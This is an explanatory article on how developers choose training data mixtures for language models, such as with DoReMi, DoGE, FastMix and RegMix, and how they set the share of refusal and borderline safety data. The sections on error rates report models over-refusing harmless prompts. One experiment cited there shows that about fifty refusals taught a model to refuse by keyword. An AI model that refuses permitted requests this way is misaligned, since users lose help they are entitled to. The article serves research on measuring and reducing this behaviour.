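# Choosing data mixtures for training language models, including safety and refusal data

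## Data mixtures, proxy models and safety data

A large language model is trained on text from many sources, such as web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers, and dialogues that the developer wrote or generated for training. The data mixture is the proportion of training text that the developer takes from each source. It affects what the model can do. It also affects which requests the model refuses, because it may include safety data, which is training text meant to reduce harmful behaviour.

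Trying out many mixtures on a full-size model costs too much, so developers train small proxy models and use them to estimate how much each source of text helps. Researchers built these methods mostly to improve general ability, measured by tests such as mathematics or coding. It is harder to establish whether the same methods can set the share of safety data, because some dangerous behaviours are so rare that a small trial may never show them.

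### Stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each of which adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. "Post-training" usually means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together.

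Mid-training has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They use the word for any phase after general pretraining and before post-training. Such a phase usually has more specialised data than pretraining (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions) but keeps some general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the word to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

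The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and mid-training used 100 billion, about a sixtieth as many. The models were then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to handle long documents, followed by post-training.

Developers can add safety data at any stage of training. Most still add it after pretraining, according to *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), though recent projects have also added it during pretraining and mid-training. A model can lose safe behaviour it learned in one stage if the next stage contains little or no safety data. Developers therefore have to choose a mixture for each stage, and a good share of safety data in one stage may depend on what the others contain.

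### Sources, shares, losses and gradients

A data source is a body of training text that the developer treats as one unit. Many papers call it a "domain". Developers usually group text by origin, so that Wikipedia is one source and GitHub another, but *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that grouping by topic gives better models under the same method and budget. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web text into 24 topics partly for this reason. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats what should count as a domain as an open question. The choice matters in practice for safety data, because a developer who puts refusals and helpful answers in one source can only raise or lower them together.

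The share of a source is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from it. Setting shares by rule takes almost no compute. Proportional sampling gives each source a share that matches its size, and uniform sampling gives every source the same share. Temperature sampling falls between these. It raises each proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Several multilingual models in the survey by Chen and colleagues used T = 3.33, which would lift a source with 10% of the text to about 34% if there were only one other source. Such rules remain the standard baseline, but they don't account for what the developer wants the model to be good at.

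The usual measure of how good a language model is on a given body of text is the loss, where lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

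The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, using new text each time. Each data source has its own gradient, and these can conflict. A step that lowers the loss on code may leave the loss on refusals unchanged or raise it.

### Two nested optimisations

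Write α for the list of shares, w for the parameters of the model, and Lᵢ(w) for the loss on source i. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, set out the choice of mixture as a problem in two levels:

Inner problem: w\*(α) is the w that minimises α₁L₁(w) + α₂L₂(w) + … + αₖLₖ(w).

Outer problem: choose α to minimise L_target(w\*(α)), where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₖ = 1.

The inner problem is ordinary training. If the developer draws text from source i with probability αᵢ, the expected training loss is the weighted sum on the first line. Its solution, w\*(α), is the model produced by training on mixture α. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out, so w\*(α) stands for the model at that point. In the outer problem, that model is scored on the target set, held-out text that represents what the developer cares about.

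The outer loss depends on α only through w\*(α), so no formula can score a mixture from its shares alone. Someone has to train a model on the mixture and then measure it. The result depends on the target set. If that set contains only mathematics problems, a source of refusal dialogues earns a share only by helping with mathematics, which it probably does not. A developer who wants the mixture to include safety data has to add the desired behaviour to the target set or set a minimum share by hand.

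Solving the problem directly would take one full training run for each candidate mixture. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. With only five sources and shares set in steps of 5%, there are 10,626 possible mixtures. Trying all of them at that price would cost about $29 billion.

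### What a proxy model replaces

A proxy model stands in for the target model, the full-size model that the developer means to train. It usually has a similar architecture but far fewer parameters, and it trains on much less text. In the equations, the developer replaces w\*(α) with the result of a small run and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. Each Olmo 3 proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. The computation in a run grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so one such proxy needs about one two-millionth of the computation used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model.

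Using a small proxy model to save compute relies on the assumption that the proxy and the target model rank mixtures in the same order, so that the best mixture for the proxy is at or near the best for the target. The proxy will be much worse than the target at everything, but this does no harm if the ranking holds. Chen and colleagues warn that a proxy inevitably introduces some bias, and that a change in architecture, training settings or data sources can mean starting the search again.

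There are two kinds of proxy methods. One-run methods, such as DoReMi and FastMix, adjust the shares while a single proxy trains, using the losses and gradients that training already produces. Many-run methods train many proxies on different mixtures, fit a function that predicts the result from the shares, and use it to find the mixture with the best predicted result. RegMix is the standard example, and in the comparison by Tan and colleagues it used 512 proxies, while FastMix used one.

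Nearly all of this work concerns the early stages of training. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 methods that go beyond simple rules, and the training stage each was designed for or tried on. Only three have an entry for supervised fine-tuning, where developers have traditionally put their safety data. A developer who uses one of the other 13 to set a refusal share in fine-tuning is using it in a setting where its inventors did not test it.

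### Kinds of safety data

The most familiar kind of safety data is refusal data, which pairs harmful requests with polite refusals. For example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's bank account, and the assistant declines, explains that this would be theft, and offers advice on protecting the user's own account.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, made refusals of this sort in bulk. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model turn the texts that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues. Written guidelines told the model to acknowledge the request without judging the person, state clearly that the assistant cannot help, say briefly why, offer a constructive alternative where one fits, and keep a respectful tone. They also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with assorted names and occupations to vary the dialogues.

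Borderline data, which pairs harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers, has the opposite effect. For example, a user asks how to shoot a bride and groom in a dark church, and the answer recommends a fast lens and a slower shutter speed. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, as containing plain and adversarial forms of both harmful and harmless requests, so it includes more elaborate borderline prompts that are structured like attacks but have no harmful intent.

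An experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows why a mixture with refusals alone can go wrong. The researchers took 256 harmful requests and chose five words common in such requests (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). They then built five versions of the training set, one for each word. In each version, only the answers to requests containing the chosen word (about 51 of them) explicitly refused, while the other answers gave just the reasons. The researchers tested the models on 250 harmless requests, 50 for each word. Each model became less willing to answer harmless requests containing the word chosen for it, and its behaviour on the other requests hardly changed. Around fifty refusals were therefore enough to make a model associate refusing with a single word, which is the sort of shortcut that borderline data should break.

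A third kind is the harmless rewrite, in which the developer has a model rewrite a harmful document in a way that keeps the facts but removes the harm. An advertisement for a fake cancer cure might become a short article on how such sellers deceive patients and how to check a treatment with a doctor. Maini and colleagues produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. They also turned refusal dialogues into educational articles on the ethics of the request, and inserted a special tag in some of the remaining harmful text to mark it as potentially unsafe. These rewrites and articles look like ordinary web pages, so they fit easily into pretraining, where there may be no user or assistant.

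### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the fraction of harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. Some developers report a similar figure as a "violation rate". Researchers measure the attack success rate by sending the model a fixed list of prompts and having a judge, often another language model, decide which answers are harmful. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took up to 300 prompts from each of nine safety benchmarks and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers.

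Attack success rates depend on the judge and on how many tries each prompt gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports follow-up experiments with 100 tries per request, in which a simple check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%. This means only that every request got at least one answer without a phrase from the list. When the author read answers by hand, the rate across 50 harmful goals was about 42%, which the paper treats as an informal estimate. In the same paper, unaltered harmful requests rarely succeeded on a single try but succeeded much more often over 100 tries. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the prompts, the judge and the number of tries are the same.

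The over-refusal rate, or false refusal rate, is the fraction of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The prompts are usually borderline, because few models refuse plainly harmless requests. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) used harmless questions from the XSTest test set, which are worded like unsafe requests. A language model classified the answers as refusals or attempts to help, and 98.33% of its classifications were correct in a check of 120 examples.

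Researchers need to measure both attack success and over-refusal because either rate alone is trivial to bring down to zero. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that a model that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero, though such a model is useless. Over-refusal likewise falls to zero if the model never declines. Models differ widely in how often they over-refuse. In that paper's tests on harmless but provocative prompts, RWKV-6 declined 32% and Zamba2 declined 3%. If a study raises the share of refusal data and reports only a fall in successful attacks, readers can't tell whether the model learned to recognise harm or just to refuse more often.

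Both rates are counts of sampled answers that a judge has sorted into categories. They are not losses, which matters for the nested problem above. The loss on a refusal text measures the probability the model assigns to that particular wording, and this probability can rise without changing the model's answer to any prompt. A method that uses losses has to assume that the loss and the rates change together.

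### Share and count

"One per cent safety data" can describe very different amounts of text. One per cent of a fine-tuning set with a million examples is 10,000 examples. If 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each are included in a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they make up 10 million tokens, or one millionth of the corpus, which is a share 10,000 times smaller.

Real datasets show similar gaps. WildJailbreak has over 262,000 prompt-response pairs, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), which would fill about a quarter of a fine-tuning set of one million examples. At 1,000 tokens per pair, the whole dataset would make up less than 0.003% of the 10-trillion-token corpus.

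The number of tokens in a source also limits its share of the mixture. A model learns less each time it rereads a document, so the Olmo 3 developers avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times. Zhao and colleagues built a safety corpus of roughly 200 million tokens for mid-training. In a pretraining budget of 6 trillion tokens, a source of that size would make up 0.023% of the mixture with seven repeats and would need 300 repeats to reach 1%. The 100 billion tokens of rewrites from Maini and colleagues, by contrast, could supply 1.7% of the same budget in one pass.

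A source's share of a mixture also depends on whether one counts tokens or documents. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, a source of short question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts has 5.9% of the tokens and 101 million documents, while a source of long reasoning traces has 1.87% of the tokens and only 401,000 documents. The first source has about three times as many tokens as the second but about 250 times as many documents. Refusals tend to be short, so a safety source can have a small share of the tokens and still contain many separate examples.

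## Estimating the value of each source from one proxy run

After the proxy run in a one-run method, the developer trains the target model using each source's final share of the mixture, or its average share over the run. Chen and colleagues call such methods "proxy optimization-based" because they search for a mixture while training the proxy.

The methods differ in the measurement they use to adjust each source's share of the mixture. DoReMi uses the gap between the proxy's loss on a source and a second small model's loss on the same source. DoGE and FastMix use gradient alignment, the dot product between a source's gradient and the target set's gradient.

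### DoReMi and excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced DoReMi, a method that later papers still use as a baseline. They trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on a default mixture. They then trained a proxy of the same size while adjusting each source's share of the data, averaged the shares over that run, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. DoReMi therefore needs two small runs, but only the second adjusts the shares.

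The excess loss of source i is Lᵢ(w) − Lᵢ(w_ref), where w stands for the proxy's parameters and w_ref for those of the finished reference model. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.0 on books and the reference model has 2.6. The excess is 0.4, and because a model of the same size has already reached 2.6, the proxy can probably get there too. A source of random characters would have a high loss under both models, so its excess would be close to zero and DoReMi would not spend training text on it. The objective is:

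min over w, max over α: Σᵢ αᵢ [Lᵢ(w) − Lᵢ(w_ref)]

For fixed parameters, the maximum is reached when all the mixture weight is on the source with the largest excess loss. Minimising that maximum therefore means reducing the largest excess loss among the sources.

In practice the shares move gradually. At every step, Xie and colleagues drew a batch in which each source was equally likely, computed the excess loss on each token, replaced negative values with zero, and averaged the results within each source to get λᵢ. They then updated the shares:

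αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηλⱼ)

They set the step size η to 1 and mixed in the uniform distribution with a weight of 0.001, which keeps every share above zero. The proxy then took a training step with each source's loss weighted by its new share. If encyclopedia, code and refusal sources started with equal shares and had excess losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, one update would change their shares to about 31%, 28% and 41%.

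These formulas do not include a target set. DoReMi treats every source as worth learning, so a developer who cares more about one source cannot specify that preference.

Xie and colleagues tested DoReMi on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with these shares had a lower loss on all 22 sources, including ArXiv, than a model of the same size trained with the default shares. Its average accuracy on five tests was 26.6%, compared with 20.0% for the default model, and it took 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the default model reached in 200,000. The two small runs used 8% as much computation as the large one.

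A model can get better at ArXiv papers after training on far fewer of them. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because very predictable text takes few examples to learn and very unpredictable text leaves little to learn. Some of the share of both can then go to the sources in between, and training more on those may also improve the model on the others. They tested this on three artificial sources with a vocabulary of three tokens. One source always repeated the same token, one picked tokens at random, and one used a single token 70% of the time. DoReMi gave the repetitive source 39%, the random source nothing and the third source 61%, and the loss on all three was lower than with equal shares. By the same logic, a source of refusals in one fixed wording would probably get a small share, because a model learns the wording quickly.

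The shares also depend on the size of the proxy. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, general web pages got only 12%, and OpenWebText2, a different collection of web pages, got 33%. Switching from the smaller proxy's shares to these would replace 57% of the training text. Models of 8 billion parameters trained on either set of shares beat one trained on the default shares, but the model using the larger proxy's shares did worse of the two, with an average accuracy of 22.4%. Xie and colleagues suspect that their method of training the proxy works less well at larger sizes.

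### DoGE and gradient alignment

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, dropped the reference model and asked which shares would lower the target loss most after a single training step. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the proxy's new parameters are:

w′ = w − η Σⱼ αⱼ ∇Lⱼ(w)

For a small step, the change in the target loss is roughly the target gradient multiplied by this movement:

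L_target(w′) − L_target(w) ≈ −η Σⱼ αⱼ Wⱼ, where Wⱼ = ∇Lⱼ(w) · ∇L_target(w)

Wⱼ is the gradient alignment of source j. A small step on that source lowers the target loss if Wⱼ is positive, raises it if Wⱼ is negative, and leaves it unchanged if Wⱼ is zero.

Taken literally, the formula would give the whole mixture to the source with the largest Wⱼ at every step. Fan and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving far from the previous shares, with a strength of μ. The best shares under that penalty follow a multiplicative rule of the same form as DoReMi's, with alignment in place of excess loss:

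αⱼ ← αⱼ exp(ηWⱼ/μ) / Σᵢ αᵢ exp(ηWᵢ/μ)

The final mixture is the average of the shares over the proxy's training.

Unlike DoReMi, DoGE can target a body of text that is not among the training sources. If the developer has no target, DoGE uses the summed loss on all the training sources. Wⱼ is then the sum of the source's alignment with the other sources and the squared length of its own gradient. A source can therefore get a larger share of the mixture because it helps with the others or because the proxy has not learned it well yet.

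### An example with three sources

In an invented example, the model has only two parameters. The target set consists of factual questions, and its gradient is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the target loss at this point. Three sources start with equal shares, and η/μ is 1.

| Source | Gradient | Alignment with (1, 0) | Share after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 45% |
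| Code | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 33% |
| Refusals | (−0.1, 1.2) | −0.1 | 22% |

The alignment of the refusals is −0.1 × 1 + 1.2 × 0 = −0.1. The update multiplies the three equal shares by exp(0.6) = 1.82, exp(0.3) = 1.35 and exp(−0.1) = 0.90, then divides by the total so they add up to one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step would lower the target loss by about 0.027 at equal shares and about 0.035 at the new shares.

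If the gradients stayed the same for ten updates, the encyclopedia would make up 95% of the mixture and refusals less than 0.1%. Gradients change as a model learns, so the mixture in a real run might not become that skewed, but Tan and colleagues describe mixtures collapsing onto one or a few sources as a common problem in current data-mixing algorithms.

The refusals have by far the longest gradient in the table, so training on them would change the model most. Nearly all of that change is in the second parameter, which has no effect on the loss for factual questions. If the target is instead the summed loss on all three sources, the target gradient is (0.8, 1.2), the alignments are 0.48, 0.24 and 1.36, and a single update raises refusals to 57%. This difference comes only from the developer's choice of target, since the refusal text is the same in both cases.

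### How DoGE performed

Fan and colleagues trained an 82-million-parameter proxy for 10,000 steps on SlimPajama, a collection with seven sources, and used the resulting source shares to train models of up to 684 million parameters. The largest model had an average perplexity of 15.8 with DoGE's shares and 16.5 with equal shares. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. DoReMi's shares gave 17.2 when its small models trained for 10,000 steps and 16.1 when they trained for 50,000.

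In this test, DoReMi did worse than equal shares unless it had five times as many steps. The test is a useful outside check on DoReMi, but the developers of a competing method ran it. They also used much smaller models than Xie and colleagues, and seven sources instead of 22.

Fan and colleagues then tried targets outside the training mixture. With code from GitHub as the target, DoGE gave 69% of the mixture to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code. With Catalan Wikipedia as the target and five larger languages as sources, it gave 52% to Spanish and 34% to French. A person would probably have made similar choices, which suggests gradient alignment picks up real similarities between bodies of text.

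The shares were fairly stable across proxy sizes. Compared with the shares from the 82-million-parameter proxy, those from a 60-million-parameter proxy differed by an average of 1.45 percentage points per source, and those from a 124-million-parameter proxy by 0.48 points. For DoReMi, the differences were 3.66 and 0.91 points. However, the largest proxy was only about twice the size of the smallest, so the test provides little evidence about a target model hundreds of times larger. Fan and colleagues considered the differences negligible and didn't train further models to see whether they mattered.

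### FastMix: loss weights instead of sampling shares

FastMix (Tan and colleagues) adjusts the shares by gradient descent, along with the model's parameters. This is hard to do if the shares are sampling probabilities, because the random choice of a source has no derivative. FastMix therefore samples all k sources equally often and multiplies the loss on each piece of text by its source's share.

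The substitution works because it changes the expected loss only by a constant factor. The inner problem samples sources according to their shares αᵢ, which gives an expected loss of Σᵢ αᵢLᵢ(w). Sampling each source with probability 1/k and multiplying its loss by αᵢ gives (1/k) Σᵢ αᵢLᵢ(w), and adjusting the learning rate compensates for the factor 1/k. Because the shares now multiply the losses, one can differentiate with respect to each share.

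Training then alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The proxy takes n₁ ordinary training steps with the current shares as loss weights.
2. The algorithm takes a training step, measures the gradient of the target loss at the new parameters, and uses it to adjust the shares.

The second update needs the derivative of the target loss with respect to each share. For a horizon of one step, it takes three lines. The training step is:

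w′ = w − η Σⱼ αⱼ ∇Lⱼ(w)

The old parameters w do not depend on αᵢ, and only one term of the sum contains αᵢ, so:

∂w′/∂αᵢ = −η ∇Lᵢ(w)

By the chain rule:

∂L_target(w′)/∂αᵢ = ∇L_target(w′) · ∂w′/∂αᵢ = −η ∇L_target(w′) · ∇Lᵢ(w)

The derivative of the target loss with respect to a source's share is the source's gradient alignment multiplied by the negative of the learning rate. Gradient descent moves each share against its derivative, so sources with positive alignment gain share and those with negative alignment lose it. In the three-source example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the target gradient still at (1, 0), the derivatives are −0.06 for the encyclopedia, −0.03 for code and +0.01 for refusals.

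FastMix and DoGE thus rely on nearly the same quantity. FastMix computes the target gradient after the training step instead of before it, updates the shares by adding instead of multiplying, and returns the final shares instead of their average.

Tan and colleagues also add a tenth of the training loss to the target loss, to stop the shares from fitting the quirks of a small target set. The other added term is a very small penalty on uneven shares.

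Shares and loss weights are equivalent in expected loss, but the result of a training run also depends on which texts the model is trained on. If the proxy samples ten sources equally, a source with a 1% share of the mixture supplies a tenth of the proxy's text, and each piece has a tiny weight. The target model is trained on far less text from that source, but at full weight.

Experiments on the earlier methods suggest that it matters whether training uses loss weights or sampling. In DoReMi, a 1-billion-parameter proxy trained with loss weights ended with an average loss of 2.02, while a model of the same size that sampled data according to the resulting shares reached 1.83. The default mixture gave 1.87, so the shares were useful even though the proxy was weak. Fan and colleagues also found that their proxy did worse than a model of the same size trained on resampled data. The proxies'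 shares kept changing during training, which may explain part of the gap.

A difference in length between the training text and the target set can also cause problems. Pretraining sequences are long, while question-and-answer examples are short, and Tan and colleagues report that their gradients diverge so much that FastMix fails. They recommend joining several short examples into one long sequence. Refusal dialogues are usually short, so a developer who used them as a target for pretraining would probably need to do the same.

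### FastMix's test results

For pretraining, Tan and colleagues used 17 sources from the Pile, with the loss on the Pile's general web pages as the target. The proxy had 1 million parameters and trained on up to 1 billion tokens. For each mixture, they then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens and tested it on 14 benchmarks. The main baselines were RegMix and CLIMB, another many-run method, which narrows its search in rounds.

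The fine-tuning experiment used eight sources, including mathematics, code, dialogue and science, and a target based on two sets of mathematics problems. The proxy was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, because very small models that can already follow instructions are hard to find. The target model had 7 billion parameters. Search compute is given in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).

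| Method | Pretraining: proxies | Pretraining: GPU-hours | Pretraining: average score | Fine-tuning: GPU-hours | Fine-tuning: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastMix | 1 | 1.3 | 48.2 | 2.2 | 65.4 |
| CLIMB | 64 | 71.9 | 47.5 | 117.4 | 59.9 |
| RegMix | 512 | 720.5 | 47.2 | 115.9 | no higher than CLIMB |

FastMix uses much less computation than RegMix or CLIMB because it needs only one proxy run. RegMix's search took about 1.4 GPU-hours per proxy and CLIMB's about 1.1, so a single FastMix run takes about as much computation as any other run of that size. A developer with enough processors could run RegMix's 512 proxies at the same time, so the difference in waiting time may be much smaller than the difference in computation.

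In pretraining, FastMix scored a modest 0.7 points above CLIMB and 1.0 above RegMix, and it had the best score on nine of the 14 benchmarks. In fine-tuning, it led by 5.5 points and came first on all four tests. Two of these were in mathematics, one in coding and one in science, so a mixture chosen for mathematics also did well elsewhere. RegMix was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Tan and colleagues had enough compute for only 64 proxies of that size. None of the four tests measured refusals or harmful answers.

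The team that developed FastMix ran all these comparisons, including the tests of competing methods. *Fast Data Mixture Optimization via Gradient Descent* was a poster at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers found the paper sound enough to present, but that doesn't mean anyone else has reproduced the numbers. An outside test would be most valuable for the 5.5-point lead in fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues also warn that, on industrial data, proxies with fewer than 500 million parameters often give noisy shares.

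### What a one-step horizon leaves out

Gradient alignment predicts the effect of the next training step, but a developer wants to know the effect of a whole run. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example how much the two effects can differ.

Their model has one parameter, θ. One source has the loss θ²/2, which is also the target loss, and the other has the loss (θ − 1)²/2. Training only on the source that matches the target is best, because it brings θ to 0. But if θ starts at −10, the gradient is −10 for the matching source, −11 for the other source and −10 for the target, so the alignments are 100 and 110. The other source gains share because its gradient is larger and, while θ is below 0, points in the same direction as the target's.

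The comparison reverses only when θ rises above zero. By then the matching source has lost most of its share, which recovers slowly because the alignments near zero are small. Das and colleagues prove that if θ starts far enough away, a one-step method drives the matching source's share to zero. If the method looks further ahead before each change, that share can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

They also derive the best horizon for a budget of N training steps. Apart from constant factors, it grows like log N if each gradient uses all the data, and like √(N log N) if each gradient uses a random batch, as in practice. For 10,000 steps, these expressions are about 9 and 300.

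The proof assumes that each source's loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of language models. The only experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The three sources were plain, rotated and mislabelled digits, and the target was rotated digits. With a short horizon, the rotated source got too small a share and the validation loss was high. Medium horizons worked best, and very long ones did worse because they left too few chances to change the shares. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in a neural network, but not how serious it is in a language model.

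Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step rule is greedy and somewhat sensitive to noise, but they keep it because the alternatives are worse in practice. Computing an exact derivative over many steps requires storing the whole sequence of steps, which quickly takes too much memory for a large model, and the approximations they consider are slow and unstable. They also noticed that some sources matter early in a run, while the most important ones dominate only after long training, so a short proxy run could easily undervalue these later sources.

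The value of a source changes over time, so one possible response is to let the shares change during the target model's training as well. Fan and colleagues divided their proxy run into stages and gave the target model the average shares of each stage in turn. Two or three stages did about as well as one fixed mixture, and ten stages did much worse.

A single dot product also cannot represent effects that depend on combinations of sources. In the one-step formula, the change in target loss is a sum with one term for each source, so no source can make another more or less useful. Safety data may well interact in this way. For example, a model that answers every request, harmful or not, would learn almost nothing from borderline data, because it already answers harmless requests that look harmful. Once refusal data has made the model too cautious, the same borderline data becomes useful. A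 method that keeps measuring gradient alignment might detect this later in the run, but an average over the run would include the early steps in which borderline data seemed useless.

### A cap on repeated text

The update rules above don't account for how much text a source contains. If a small source has high alignment, its share can rise until the target model trains on the same documents dozens of times. Proxy runs are short, so they may never reach the point where repetition starts to hurt.

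Tan and colleagues found that the penalty on uneven shares helped on clean academic datasets but was not very effective on industrial data. They recommend a strict cap on every source instead, for example at three times its original size. With that cap, the safety corpus of Zhao and colleagues could make up at most 0.6% of a 100-billion-token mid-training phase.

For a source this small, the cap may determine its share of the mixture regardless of the gradients. If so, a developer who wants more safety data in the mixture has to write or generate more.

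### In-Run Data Shapley and single examples

The same first-order approximation can estimate the value of a single document. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. Each player receives the average increase in profit when that player joins a group, taken over all the groups the player could join. Here, the players are training examples and the profit is the improvement on the target set. Calculating the values directly would require a separate training run for each group of examples, and twenty examples form more than a million groups.

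In-Run Data Shapley divides the problem into single training steps. Within one small step, the effect of a group of examples is approximately the sum of their separate effects, so an example adds the same amount whichever group it joins. Its Shapley value for that step is simply:

η ∇L_target(w) · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on example z, and a positive value means the example lowered the target loss. The paper's formula has the opposite sign because it measures the change in loss. An example's total value is the sum of its values over all the steps in which it appeared in the batch. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the first-order estimate of the change in loss at one step was generally within 10% of the true change.

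Wang and colleagues also derive a second-order version that includes some of the combination effects a single dot product misses. It subtracts an amount that depends on how similar an example is to the rest of its batch and on how sharply the target loss curves. With the encyclopedia gradient (0.6, 0), the target gradient (1, 0), a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, the first-order value is 0.30. The second-order value is 0.255 if the example is alone in the batch, and 0.12 per copy if the batch consists of four identical copies. This version was within 4% of the true change in loss for GPT-2, but it covers only interactions within one batch, not effects that build up over thousands of steps.

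Computing a separate gradient for every example would normally make training far slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the dot products between gradients without building the full gradients. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output, both of which are lists of numbers that ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two such gradients equals the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the dot product of the two error signals. The first-order version took about as long as normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long.

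Wang and colleagues applied the method while training GPT-2 on the parts of the Pile without copyrighted material. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values, although the creators of the Pile had already filtered it several times. When Wang and colleagues removed those texts and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is stronger evidence than a ranking alone, because it shows that acting on the estimates improved training.

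The values also changed during training. With a mathematical text as the target, the value of general web pages was positive in the first few steps, then negative, and finally close to zero, while ArXiv papers contributed far more than any other source. A developer who measured alignment only at the start would have overestimated the value of the web pages. Because the values describe the mixture that the model was trained on, they also don't directly show what would happen if one source had a much larger share.

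Another limitation is that the formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters directly against the gradient. Developers commonly train language models with a different optimiser, Adam, which also rescales each parameter's change according to the recent size of its gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the original method does not carry over directly to Adam. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam and found it worked well enough in their experiments. FastMix's one-step formula also assumes plain gradient descent, even though Tan and colleagues allow Adam for the training itself.

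## Regression over many small runs, and transfer to larger models

In many-run methods, the developer draws a few dozen or a few hundred mixtures at random, trains a small model on each, and fits a function that predicts the target score from each data source's share of the mixture. The developer can then use the function to estimate scores for many more mixtures without training on them.

The shares stay fixed during each run, so the score reflects a whole, though short, training run, whereas gradient alignment estimates only the effect of the next step. The fitted function can also represent sources that help or hinder each other. However, the method needs many runs, and the developer has more decisions to get right: which mixtures to try, what kind of function to fit and how small the models can be.

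### RegMix

In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set the pattern that most later work follows. They took 17 sources from the Pile and trained 512 proxy models, which they describe as having 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens each. Their target was the loss on the Pile's general web pages, which come from the public archive Common Crawl.

Liu and colleagues drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to one. They centred it on the sizes of the sources so that very small sources would not often get large shares, because a full-size run would not have enough text from those sources to use such a mixture. They also varied the distribution's spread, so that some runs took almost all their text from one or two sources and others used a broad blend.

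Liu and colleagues compared two predictors. Linear regression multiplies each source's share by a coefficient and adds up the results. LightGBM adds up many small decision trees, so it can represent thresholds and combinations of sources. Either can rate a million mixtures in seconds. They averaged the 100 best-rated mixtures instead of using only the top one.

To test the predictions, RegMix trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on new mixtures, using 25 billion tokens each, and compared their predicted ranking by loss with the actual one. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for linear regression. The mixture that RegMix rated best had the lowest loss of the 64. By the paper's estimate, training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the computation needed to train one of the 1-billion-parameter models.

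However, these 64 mixtures differed widely. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the models' scores ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. Ranking mixtures that far apart is easier than choosing among several good ones.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a fixed budget should go to more proxies or to longer runs. The rank correlation stopped improving at about 0.25 billion tokens per proxy but kept rising with the number of proxies. 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion each.

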